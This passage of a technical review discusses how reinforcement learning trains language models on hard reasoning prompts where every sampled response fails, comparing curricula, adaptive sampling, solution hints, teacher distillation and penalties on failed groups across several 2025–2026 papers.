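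Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved about 20 per cent of 3×3 graphs but earned no reward on 10×10 graphs. A model that picked a branch at random and could follow it to its end would solve 10×10 graphs a tenth of the time. That Qwen never succeeded therefore suggests that it couldn't reliably trace a ten-node path.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained with groups of five for up to 1,000 steps or 24 hours. Dr. GRPO failed on the hard graphs, as expected. So did three methods that seem suited to sparse rewards:

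- **VinePPO** assigns credit to individual steps. It generates three completions from the point before a step and three from the point after, and the difference in average reward is the step's advantage. When every completion fails, the difference is zero.
- **Progress Rewards** also scores steps, but a separate model, called a prover, generates the completions. The default prover failed every time too.
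- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** aims for at least one success among $N$ attempts, here eight, which should encourage more varied responses. The model never found a success, and in some runs its responses degenerated into repeated characters.

The two step-scoring methods take about five times as long per training step, so Prakash and Buvanesh ran them about five times longer, but both methods still received no reward. All four methods learned 3×3 graphs, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the failure.

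Two stronger provers, which solved about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard graphs, produced nonzero step advantages about 50 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively. The model being trained still never solved a hard graph, and its responses often became repetitive. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model for their judgments to be useful. To help, a gradient must therefore be nonzero and also point toward behavior that the model can use.

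For the best-of-N method, they blame weights that become very large when the model nearly always fails. In their printed formula, only the weight on correct responses does this. With $N = 8$, the weight on wrong responses stays between 7 and 8 at every failure rate. A simpler explanation is that with no correct responses to reinforce, every update only pushed the model away from what it had written.

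### Which easier graphs helped

Adding easier graphs to the training data solved the problem without any change to the algorithm, but only with the right kind of easier graph. Each mixture below contained equal numbers of every type, and Dr. GRPO trained the model on it:

| Added to the 10×10 graphs | Result on new 10×10 graphs |
|---|---|
| 5 branches, 5-node paths | Learned |
| 2 branches, 5-node paths | Not learned |
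| 5 branches, 2-node paths | Not learned |
| All three types | Learned |

In both failed mixtures, the average training reward leveled off at about 0.5 because the model learned only the easy half. With two-node paths, the answer is a single lookup in the list of connections, so the model never had to search. With two branches, it often explored only two before answering. That habit can't fully explain the failure, because two branches out of ten would contain the endpoint one time in five, often enough to give most groups of five a success. The model presumably also failed to follow the longer paths accurately.

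The 65 per cent prover is the best evidence for the transfer premise, because it was the same kind of model trained only on 5×5 graphs. Without any training on 10×10 graphs, it went from solving none of them to solving most. At that pass rate, 88 per cent of groups of five are mixed, so the model can start learning from the hard graphs directly.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every available difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which easier tasks will help. The mixture worked in their experiment even though two of the three easier types did not help on their own. They leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or coding, where easier problems don't come from lowering two numbers in a generator.

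### Easy mathematics problems and slower learning

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found the opposite in mathematics. They collected 256 hard problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens for each. They then trained the model with GRPO on these problems alone, or mixed with easier ones that it solved about 30 per cent of the time. The hard-problem scores are for the training problems themselves, while AIME and HMMT are separate competitions:

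| Training data | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

Adding easy problems reduced single-attempt accuracy on the hard ones. The model solved fewer hard problems during training when the added problems had a success rate of about 60 per cent than when the rate was 30 per cent.

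Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on tasks where it already earns rewards, at the expense of tasks where it earns none. Hard prompts mostly produce zero-advantage groups, so easy prompts supply nearly all of the update. If that update lowers the pass rate on hard prompts, they provide almost no gradient to counteract it.

They also trained on just one hard problem and one easy problem. An easy problem whose text was unlike the hard one's made learning on the hard problem much slower than training on it alone. A similar easy problem did better, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it beat training on the hard problem alone. The main text reports that it slightly sped up learning, while the figure's caption reports that it took many more steps.

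Another possible explanation for much of the decline in the larger experiment is that the model got less practice on the hard problems. *POPE* lists a single training length of 1,000 steps. If every run used it and drew prompts evenly, each hard problem got half as many attempts in the equal mixture as in training on hard problems alone, and about a fifth as many in the larger mixture. The gains in single-attempt accuracy over the untrained model were 59 and 13 per cent, respectively, of the gain from training on hard problems alone.

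Two other results suggest that less practice on the hard problems isn't the full explanation. In the equal mixture, pass@32 on the hard problems rose quickly at first and then leveled off below the run without easy problems. If less practice were the only cause, it should have kept rising. And when the researchers gave the model hints for the hard problems, single-attempt accuracy reached 14.0 per cent even with about 1,000 easy problems in the mix, so diluting the data did little harm once the model had successes to learn from.

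The AIME and HMMT scores also complicate the claim that easy problems don't transfer. The equal mixture raised accuracy by 7.6 points on AIME and 6.2 on HMMT over training on hard problems alone. The model improved on problems it hadn't trained on, but mostly on those closer to its existing ability.

### Why the results differ

| | Graph search | *POPE* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
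| Starting pass rate on hard tasks | No successes | 0.6% on average |
| Relation of easy tasks to hard ones | Same procedure, smaller graph | Other mathematics problems |
| Tasks used to measure success | New graphs of the same type | The hard training problems |
| Effect of adding easy tasks | From no successes to solving the task | From 13.6% to 8.2% |

The difference most likely comes from how the easy tasks relate to the hard ones. A 5×5 graph requires the same search as a 10×10 graph, only with fewer and shorter branches. Two competition problems can have the same pass rate but need entirely different ideas. The graph study also found a negative result, in which the model learned the 2×5 and 5×2 graphs but made no progress on the hard ones. Pass rates alone are therefore not enough to predict which easy prompts will help.

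The starting pass rate matters too. *POPE*'s hard problems could occasionally be solved, despite the 128 failures. Their average pass rate was 0.6 per cent, so up to about 4.5 per cent of groups of eight would be mixed at the start, and training on the hard problems alone made real progress. Adding easy problems therefore had to improve on a method that already worked, whereas on the hard graphs the model learned nothing without them.

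A few experiments could separate these explanations. Repeating the *POPE* comparison with the same number of attempts at each hard problem would remove the effect of dilution. Training on the easy problems alone and then testing on the hard ones with many samples would measure transfer directly, as the experiment with the 5×5 model did for graphs. A third experiment could use a mathematics curriculum whose easier problems share a solution method with the hard ones. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) proposes material of this kind, having the model work through a series of checkable subproblems and then the original problem in one response, so the easy parts are steps toward the hard answer.

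### Whether the order itself matters

Prakash and Buvanesh mixed easy and hard graphs from the start, and the model still learned the easy ones first. GRPO produces this order without a schedule because early updates come from prompts the model can already solve sometimes, and harder prompts start to contribute as their pass rates rise. An explicit schedule avoids generating responses to prompts the model can't yet solve, but it may not change much about what the model learns.

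In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) compared uniform sampling with schedules that went from easy to hard or from hard to easy, either one difficulty level at a time or with a gradually changing range of levels. They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on generated arithmetic and logic problems, using GRPO, PPO and supervised fine-tuning. Every schedule had the same number of gradient updates. No schedule consistently beat uniform sampling.

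The GRPO results for their smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, show both transfer and the lack of an ordering effect. The level is the number of reasoning steps in the chain problems and the number of given quantities in the addition-style problems:

| Problem type and level | In training data? | Untrained | Uniform | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, level 5 | Yes | 39% | 90% | 91% |
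| Chain, level 10 | No | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| Part–whole, level 10 | Yes | 4% | 94% | 94% |
| Part–whole, level 13 | No | 0% | 85% | 84% |
| Part–whole, level 16 and above | No | 0% | 53% | 52% |

Training on only levels 2 to 10 of the part–whole problems raised the model's success rate at level 13 from almost zero to about 85 per cent. As with the graphs, the harder problems extended a procedure the model had learned on easier ones. These models came from several families, which is another reason to think the conflict with *POPE* comes more from the tasks than from the choice of model.

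The finding that order doesn't matter is less general. Even the hardest part–whole level in the training data started with a pass rate of 4 per cent, at which 28 per cent of groups of eight are mixed, so uniform sampling had a usable signal from the beginning and a curriculum could add little. Mordig and colleagues also measured only final accuracy, so they would have missed any gain in learning speed, and they tested only fixed schedules, not ones that respond to the model's performance.

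*Reasoning Gym* tested such a schedule and found a benefit. With its rule of moving on at 70 per cent, a 3-billion-parameter model learned faster and ended with a higher reward than one trained on a uniform mix of all word lengths. This result covers only one model on one task. The rule also keeps training away from words that are far too long or far too short, so the gain could come from that filtering as easily as from the order.

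Other favorable results have the same ambiguity. *CurES* (2025) reports convergence up to 5.5 times as fast as GRPO with uniform sampling, but the method changes both how often the trainer draws each prompt and how many responses it generates for it. Both changes could help even if training on one prompt never made another easier. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a theoretical comparison of the samples needed for a whole curriculum and for the final task alone. The analysis assumes that earlier tasks are simpler by a constant factor and that the model can move on from each one with a larger error. The graph and mathematics experiments give conflicting evidence on whether real sets of problems have that structure.

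*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested the effect of ordering separately from the effect of filtering in pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. It took the data from the successful part of a curriculum, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled data did better than a random sample of the full dataset, which is the effect of filtering, and the ordered data did better still. The comparison somewhat favors the ordered runs, because the researchers chose three that had peaked early and cut the data off at each run's best point. The same control would still work in reinforcement learning. The trainer would record every prompt that a curriculum used and train a second model on the same prompts in random order, with the same number of responses.

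The possible saving in computation is easier to estimate. Suppose every response to half the prompts fails until transfer makes those prompts solvable 200 steps into a 1,000-step run. A perfectly timed curriculum would skip them for those 200 steps and save 10 per cent of the run's responses. If transfer took 800 steps, it would save 40 per cent. But nobody can be sure when the hard prompts will become solvable, so the trainer has to keep testing some of them, and each test that comes too early produces another all-fail group.

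## Obtaining a first success: more samples, hints and demonstrations

One correct response turns an all-fail group into a mixed one. The trainer can sample more responses until one succeeds, or make success more likely with outside help, such as part of a written solution or the output of a stronger model. Extra sampling needs no new information, but the number of samples required rises steeply as the pass rate falls. Outside help reduces that number, but what the model learns with help doesn't always carry over to the unaided prompt.

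### What a first success costs

Let $E$ be the expected number of responses up to and including the first correct one. The trainer always samples at least one response, and with probability $1-p$ that response fails and the search starts again, so

$$E = 1 + (1-p)E \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

| Pass rate | Average responses to a first success | Responses for a 95% chance of one | Chance of one within 32 responses |
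|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 59 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 28% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.3% |

At a pass rate of 0.0001, one success costs more responses than a full *DAPO* batch of 8,192.

Sampling until a success appears takes almost as many responses as drawing fixed groups. At a pass rate of 0.01, a search needs 100 responses on average, while fixed groups of eight need 104, or about 13 groups. An ordinary run spreads those groups over 13 epochs, whereas a search makes all its attempts in one step. Allowing more samples for hard prompts therefore produces more successes, partly by using responses saved on easier prompts, but each success still takes about as many responses.

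### Giving hard prompts more responses

*Reinforce-Ada* lets the number of responses depend on the results so far. Its sequential version works as follows:

1. Every prompt in the batch starts as active.
2. The trainer samples a round of responses to each active prompt, and the verifier scores them.
3. A prompt becomes inactive once it has enough correct responses. Under a stricter "balanced" rule, it also needs enough incorrect ones.
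4. The trainer repeats steps 2 and 3 until no prompt is active or the budget runs out. The limit was 32 responses per prompt in the main experiments.
5. It computes the mean reward over all the responses to a prompt, then keeps only four of them for the update, half of them correct if possible. The advantage of each is its reward minus that mean.

If one of 32 attempts at a prompt succeeds, the mean reward is 0.031. The update then uses the correct response, with an advantage of +0.97, and three of the 31 wrong ones, with an advantage of −0.03 each.

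The justification is a change of objective, from the average pass rate to the average logarithm of the pass rate. In the earlier notation,

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \mu_+$$

so the factor of $p$ that shrinks the gradient of hard prompts disappears. *Reinforce-Ada* points out that the trainer can apply the weight of $1/p$ either by multiplying the gradient or by sampling $1/p$ times as many responses. Multiplying doesn't help when a small group has no successes.

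The paper's formula for the sequential version seems to apply this weight twice. It multiplies the update by $1/\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed pass rate, to restore the weighting that it says is lost in cutting each prompt down to four responses. But keeping equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses already favors hard prompts. If the trainer finds enough of both, the expected update is

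$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-p)\mu_+ - p\,\mu_-\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\frac{1-p}{p}+\frac{p}{1-p}\Big]\nabla p$$

which is about $\nabla p/(2p)$ when $p$ is small. Another factor of $1/\hat{p}$ would make the weight grow with $1/p^2$. The paper's pseudocode leaves that factor out, which fits the stated objective better.

Another version estimates pass rates from earlier epochs and samples a number of responses for each prompt proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat{p}}$. A prompt with an estimated pass rate of 0.01 gets five times as many responses as one at 0.25. If the number were proportional to $1/\hat{p}$, it would get 25 times as many. In a test of that rule, hard prompts took up too large a share of the responses.

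### What the extra responses bought

*Reinforce-Ada* trained each model for 600 steps and averaged accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | Responses generated per prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 8 | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.3% |
| Estimated budgets | about 8 | 46.5% |
| Sequential, balanced | about 8 to 10 | 47.6% |

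The balanced rule matched groups of 16 while generating little more than half as many responses. This is the most useful comparison, but the paper made it on only one model. On three others, the balanced rule beat groups of four by 1.1 to 1.3 points, though some of that gain could come from generating more responses. Each step with the balanced rule took 2.8 times as long as a GRPO step with groups of four on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter model.

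Not all of the balanced rule's gain comes from first successes. Late in training, it spends more of its budget looking for rare failures on easy prompts. The rule that requires only correct responses gained 0.8 or 0.9 points over groups of four on every model. That is most of the balanced rule's gain on three models, but about a third of it on the smallest.

The experiments also provide little evidence about prompts the model almost never solves, because the training set excluded any prompt with no successes in 16 attempts. A harder set contained only prompts with one or two successes in 16, and there the balanced rule's lead over GRPO grew from 2.3 to 3.6 points on the smallest model. When the researchers sampled 16 new responses to each of 5,000 of these prompts, 984 prompts had no successes. After training, the model solved those 984 prompts 34.1 per cent of the time with GRPO and 36.7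 per cent with the balanced rule, so ordinary GRPO achieved most of the improvement without any adaptive budget.

A simpler approach is to enlarge every group. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) took this approach with CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model in the hundred-billion-parameter class, and reports that tuning the number of samples per prompt cut the rate of zero-advantage groups by 17 per cent. If the cut is relative, a rate of 50 per cent would fall to 41.5 per cent; if it is in percentage points, the rate would fall to 33 per cent. The figure also combines all-fail and all-pass groups, so it doesn't show how many failed prompts gained a first success. The team chose the final group size by weighing this benefit against the extra generation it required. It also added penalties for length and repetition, which can break ties between failed responses.

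### Why encouraging exploration failed

If more samples are too expensive, the trainer could try to make them more varied. Qu and colleagues tested this on the 256 problems that their 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times each. They tried three changes to the training objective:

- **An entropy bonus**, with a KL penalty, rewarded less predictable text. The share of problems with no success in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO, while the model's output became uncontrollably random early in training.
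- **A higher upper limit on clipping**, as in *DAPO*, let the update raise the probability of rare tokens further. This also increased randomness without solving more problems.
- **Optimizing pass@k directly** rewarded the model for at least one success among several attempts. Results worsened as $k$ increased.

The entropy bonus acts on one token at a time, but a correct solution needs thousands of tokens to fit together. Suppose the added randomness creates a 0.1 per cent chance, at each token, of an error that ruins the solution. The chance of completing a 5,000-token solution without such an error is then only 0.7 per cent.

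The other two changes need a success before they can do anything useful. Clipping can hold back a correct response only if the model has sampled one. For pass@k, the gradient is

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

so the objective multiplies the ordinary gradient by at most $k$, and a group with no successes still provides no estimate of that gradient. Qu and colleagues add that rewarding a set of attempts together narrows the gap between correct and incorrect ones, which slows learning from the few successes that do occur. Their results varied a lot with the clipping limit, so these tests don't rule out every setting.

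### Part of a solution in the prompt

Qu and colleagues had more success with POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), which gives the model the opening of a reference solution:

1. For each hard problem, the trainer takes a solution written by a person or another reliable source and tries openings of several lengths. It chooses the shortest from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, it uses a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
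2. It builds a second prompt containing the problem, the opening and an instruction to continue from there.
3. It trains with GRPO on equal numbers of aided and unaided prompts.

The model receives the opening of the reference text as input, and the loss covers only the tokens it writes after that, so it never trains to reproduce the reference text. If an opening raises the pass rate from 0.5 per cent to 20 per cent, the share of groups of eight responses that contain both successes and failures rises from 4 per cent to 83 per cent.

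All the scores below are for unaided problems. The last two rows show what happened when the model imitated the reference solutions instead:

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| GRPO without solutions | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
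| Imitating whole solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Imitating the opening and a successful completion | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |

POPE's gains therefore remain when the help is removed. Measured by pass@16, it solves about 25 more of the 256 hard problems within 16 attempts. Those problems were used in training, so part of that gain could come from remembering the route in the reference solution, but the improvement on the two separate competitions can't. Single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems rose by only about two points, though it rose much more when the training data also included easy problems.

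Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with an opening helps even when the opening is absent because the model restates and re-examines the given steps, and so passes through stages of reasoning that it could also reach alone. Once it has learned to finish from such a stage, an unaided attempt only needs to get that far. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or paraphrase anything in the opening. With this instruction, the model solved more problems with help but had a lower pass@32 without it. This supports their explanation and shows that a higher success rate on aided prompts isn't a reliable measure of learning.

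The method needs a written solution to every hard problem and, before training, a search for a suitable opening. It also adds a copy of each prompt with help included. But it doesn't need a stronger model or any change to how responses are generated.

### Training on text the model would not have written

Imitating the whole solution uses more of the same information than POPE does, but it performed far worse. The text differs from what the model would have written, and imitation produces the largest gradients on the tokens the model found least likely. When the model is trained to predict a token it gave probability $\pi$, the gradient on that token's logit (the raw score that determines the probability) is $1-\pi$. This gradient is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001. Many of the unlikely tokens in a human solution reflect brevity, notation or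 phrasing rather than the idea the model was missing.

Adding the solution to a GRPO group still leaves a mismatch, because the policy gradient assumes that the model sampled the responses. Importance sampling can correct for text from another source, but if each of a response's 500 tokens is half as likely under the model as under the source, the response gets a weight of $2^{-500}$ and has practically no effect. Without the correction, the response has a large effect, but the expected update is no longer the gradient of the pass rate. Qu and colleagues tried LUFFY, which adds reference solutions to the group, and couldn't get it to train stably on their hard problems.

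The last row of the table is closely comparable to POPE because it uses the same openings. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy on AIME fell by ten points when the openings were training targets and rose by five when they were input. Reinforcement learning after imitation solved almost no more of the hard problems than ordinary GRPO. However, the imitated solutions were written in a human style and covered a small set of problems. Solutions from a similar language model should differ less from what the model itself would write.

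### A teacher's signal in the loss

Several methods use a stronger model, the teacher, to supply the gradient that failed groups lack. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to questions that the model being trained keeps failing. It requires a solution for each of these questions, and its extra computation is mainly the fine-tuning.

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, propose RSTG, which combines this kind of imitation with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores every token. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

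$$A_t = \log \pi^*(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give the token after the same preceding text. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. The tokens have different advantages even when all the responses fail, so this breaks the premise that each whole response has only one reward.

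RSTG leaves mixed groups to GRPO and treats an all-fail group as follows:

1. It multiplies the token advantages by the teacher's success rate on that prompt, measured over eight responses.
2. It keeps only the tokens where the student is most uncertain or differs most from the teacher.
3. It adds a supervised loss on the shortest of the teacher's correct responses.
4. It gives the teacher's terms a small weight, which falls from 0.005 to 0.001 during training.

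Han and colleagues compared the methods on three pairs of models. Each cell gives average accuracy on mathematics, then on code. These tests don't use the teacher.

| Student and teacher | GRPO | GRPO with plain distillation | ReLIFT | RSTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B and 4B | 51.6 / 60.0 | 51.4 / 64.6 | 52.5 / 60.6 | 55.4 / 67.1 |
| 4B and 4B | 64.9 / 71.6 | 63.4 / 79.0 | 65.1 / 80.8 | 66.9 / 82.1 |
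| 3B and 14B | 27.4 / 51.9 | 27.8 / 61.6 | 27.2 / 62.1 | 28.7 / 63.5 |

RSTG had the highest average score in every row. On code, ReLIFT achieved most of that gain for two of the three pairs, so any reasonable use of the teacher may help there. On mathematics, the four-point gain for the smallest student is less certain than it looks, because the two small AIME benchmarks make up half the average. These benchmark scores don't show how many of the failed training prompts the student later solved.

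For the smallest student, adding the supervised loss raised the average from 53.2 to 55.4, the largest single step. Han and colleagues attribute this to the supervised loss counteracting the negative advantages that distillation gives most tokens. But the average of $A_t$ over the student's own tokens is minus the KL divergence from the teacher, so it can't be positive, and by the earlier baseline argument, such an offset adds noise without changing the expected gradient. A simpler explanation is that the teacher's responses give the student a correct solution to learn from, whereas token scores on a failed response only mark the tokens the teacher would have been unlikely to produce.

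RSTG required only moderate extra computation because about 16 per cent of prompts failed completely at the start. With the 14-billion-parameter teacher, it added about 12 hours in a run of roughly two and a half days on eight GPUs. Sampling one teacher response to each of the 57,000 mathematics problems took another two hours on two GPUs, so sampling eight per problem would take about 16 hours. RSTG also needs a teacher whose token probabilities are available, and the student model learns little from a prompt that the teacher usually fails.

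### Revising a failed response

*LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires only the correct final answer, which the verifier usually has already, and not a teacher or a written solution. When a whole group fails, it takes the first 80 per cent of one response's reasoning and replaces the tokens with adjustable vectors. It then runs ten optimization steps to make the correct answer more likely and the original failed ending less likely, while keeping the vectors close to real tokens. The model writes a new ending, and if the answer is correct, the trainer converts the vectors back into text and adds the revised response to the group.

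Because the optimization uses the answer, it could produce a beginning that gives the answer away instead of improving the reasoning. Restricting the vectors to mixtures of real token embeddings reduces this risk. The model may still rarely generate the revised text on its own, so some of the mismatch remains.

Guo and colleagues trained on prompts that the model had failed in all 32 attempts, then tested it unaided on four mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model was 19.4 per cent with GRPO in groups of eight, 21.0 with groups of 16 and 22.6 with revision. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14.7, 17.7 and 18.1. Doubling the group size therefore gave half as much improvement as revision for the larger model and almost 90 per cent as much for the smaller. Revision adds no computation on prompts with a success, but each revised response requires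 up to ten rounds of backpropagation through the model.

### A teacher's work in the prompt

Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ZPPO), use a teacher but keep its text out of the loss. They trained students of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters on questions about images, with a 27-billion-parameter teacher. A question counts as hard if fewer than half of the student's responses are correct, so the method covers more than all-fail groups. For hard questions, the trainer can add two kinds of prompt:

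- **A comparison prompt** contains one correct response from the teacher and one wrong response from the student, in random order and without saying which is which.
- **A negative prompt** lists the student's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, and tells the student that they are all wrong.

The teacher first shortens these responses. The student then samples a new group of responses to each added prompt, and the trainer uses these groups alongside the ordinary ones in the same update. The trainer also puts hard questions in a replay buffer and redraws them until at least half of the student's unaided responses are correct or the buffer is full.

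The added prompts still helped when questions came up again later. For the 2-billion-parameter student, 1,566 questions entered the buffer with no correct responses and were later repeated. The student eventually reached the 50 per cent mark on 432 of them (28 per cent), compared with 73 of 2,035 (4 per cent) with the buffer but no added prompts. Neither part was enough alone, since the added prompts without the buffer did no better on the image benchmarks than the buffer without the added prompts.

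Changing the comparison prompt shows how much the form of the help matters. All of these runs used the replay buffer, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged whether the student had copied:

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy with help, start and end | Responses copied | Unaided: language | Unaided: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 47.4% | 59.2% |
| A correct and a wrong response | 23% → 56% | 14% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
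| The same, with the answers removed | 22% → 55% | 16% | 48.5% | 60.0% |
| The same, but not anonymized | 67% → 89% | 79% | 46.5% | 57.9% |
| Only the correct response | 88% → 95% | 87% | 46.3% | 57.6% |

The prompts that produced the most correct responses gave the worst unaided results. If the student gets its reward by copying, the update reinforces copying, which doesn't help on a prompt with nothing to copy.

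Lee and colleagues also ran their own comparison with methods that put teacher solutions in the loss, adding the replay buffer to each. Training used only image questions, so the language and video benchmarks test skills outside the training data:

| Method | 0.8B: language / images / video | 2B: language / images / video |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 / 45.5 / 50.5 | 47.4 / 59.2 / 61.9 |
| ReLIFT | 28.1 / 46.9 / 49.6 | 47.1 / 60.4 / 61.5 |
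| ZPPO | 33.1 / 50.3 / 52.9 | 50.4 / 62.0 / 63.2 |

ReLIFT improved on GRPO for images but did slightly worse on language and video. This would fit with imitation teaching the student the teacher's way of answering one kind of question. Five earlier methods that supply all or part of a solution, including LUFFY, also scored below GRPO on language with the smaller student, at between 26.5 and 27.0 per cent.

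ZPPO's lead is large, but its designers chose the settings and data for every method. ReLIFT did better in tests by Han and colleagues, where it beat GRPO on code by about ten points for two of three students. Extra generation doesn't seem to explain ZPPO's lead, since GRPO with twice as many responses took longer than ZPPO and gained at most half a point on any average.

The comparison also conflicts with POPE. Lee and colleagues built a version of GRPO that puts the opening of a solution in the prompt and excludes it from the loss, much as POPE does. On language, it scored 27.1 per cent for the smaller student and 46.3 for the larger, both below GRPO. The students may have been too small, since POPE's explanation depends on a model that follows instructions well and re-examines its own steps. The questions were also easier, because ZPPO helps with any question that the student fails more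 than half the time, including many that it could have learned from without help.

ZPPO's teacher has to attempt the questions and shorten the responses, and its ability limits the method. As students get larger, the teacher also fails a larger share of the questions they fail. The gain over the untrained student on images falls from 9.3 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 2.8 at 9 billion. When neither model can solve a question, the trainer has only failed responses to work with.

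## Penalising the failures anyway

When every response in a group fails, the trainer can still penalise them by assigning negative advantages instead of zero, which makes those responses less likely. The probability they lose has to go to other responses, but the group's rewards don't show which of those are correct.

Published results conflict on whether it helps to penalise groups in which every response fails. Nie and colleagues report 73.8 per cent accuracy on GSM8K with a uniform penalty, against 28.4 per cent without one. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested almost the same penalty and concluded that training on all-fail groups does harm.

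### How the penalties differ

| Method | Advantage in an all-fail group | What it penalizes most |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $-1$ | All responses equally |
| RL-ZVP | $-\alpha\,(H_{\max}-H_t)$ for token $t$ | Tokens at points where the model was certain |
| LENS | $0.25\,\big(\tilde r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\tilde r)\big)$ | Responses the model was confident in |
| Linear-R, Sqrt-R | $-1$ | All responses equally |
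| Plateau-R | $-0.5$ | All responses equally |

The Sign advantage is $A = 2r-1$, so a correct response gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1, regardless of the other responses in the group. This is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1. Nie and colleagues present it as the simplest fixed reference, not as a new algorithm.

RL-ZVP uses GRPO for mixed groups. In tied groups, it sets each token's advantage from the entropy $H_t$, which measures how uncertain the model was about the next token. In an all-pass group, the advantage is $+\alpha H_t$. In an all-fail group, it is $-\alpha(H_{\max}-H_t)$, where $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the response. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $H_{\max} = 5$, a token the model was certain of gets an advantage of −0.5 and the most uncertain token gets 0. Le and colleagues reason that uncertain tokens are often where a line of reasoning branches, and that the model should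 stay free to try those branches again.

LENS starts from a classifier. Feng and colleagues treat the probability $\pi$ that the model gives a response, divided by a difficulty factor $D$, as a prediction that the response is correct. Fitting this prediction by maximum likelihood gives each correct response a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of $-\pi/(D-\pi)$, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. The probability of a long response is tiny, so LENS uses the geometric mean of its token probabilities, $\bar\pi$, instead. In an all-fail group, the reward is

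$$\tilde r_i = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\bar\pi_i}{D-\bar\pi_i}, \qquad D = 2\max_j \bar\pi_j$$

The most confident response gets $-1/G$, and the others get smaller penalties. LENS then subtracts the group mean, so the less confident wrong responses have positive advantages and become more likely.

Heckel and colleagues derive their penalty from the weight they give to hard prompts. For an observed pass rate $\hat p$, Linear-R sets the advantage to $(r_i-\hat p)/\hat p$. With one success in eight responses, the correct response gets +7 and each wrong one gets −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 in GRPO. A wrong response gets −1 however many successes the group contains, and Linear-R keeps that value when there are none. Sqrt-R and Plateau-R are variations on the same weighting.

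Other methods change the baseline. Feng and colleagues mention NGRPO, which calibrates the advantage so that failed groups no longer get zero, and a method by Xu and Ding that keeps a running baseline for each prompt. If that baseline is 0.1, every response in a failed group gets an advantage of −0.1.

### How a penalty can raise the pass rate

The case for a uniform penalty rests on two earlier results, $p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_- = 0$ and $\nabla p = p\mu_+$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses. Moving away from the average wrong response therefore gives

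$$-\mu_- = \frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$$

which is the direction that raises the pass rate. An all-fail group occurs with probability $(1-p)^G$, so its contribution to Sign's average update is

$$(1-p)^G\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = (1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^G\big]$$

The last expression is the gradient of pass@$G$ divided by $G$. Nie and colleagues prove this and conclude that all-fail groups raise the chance of at least one success in $G$ attempts. That is true, but for a single prompt the gradients of pass@1, pass@$G$ and every other pass@$k$ point in the direction of $\nabla p$. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Sign favors exploration over single-attempt accuracy.

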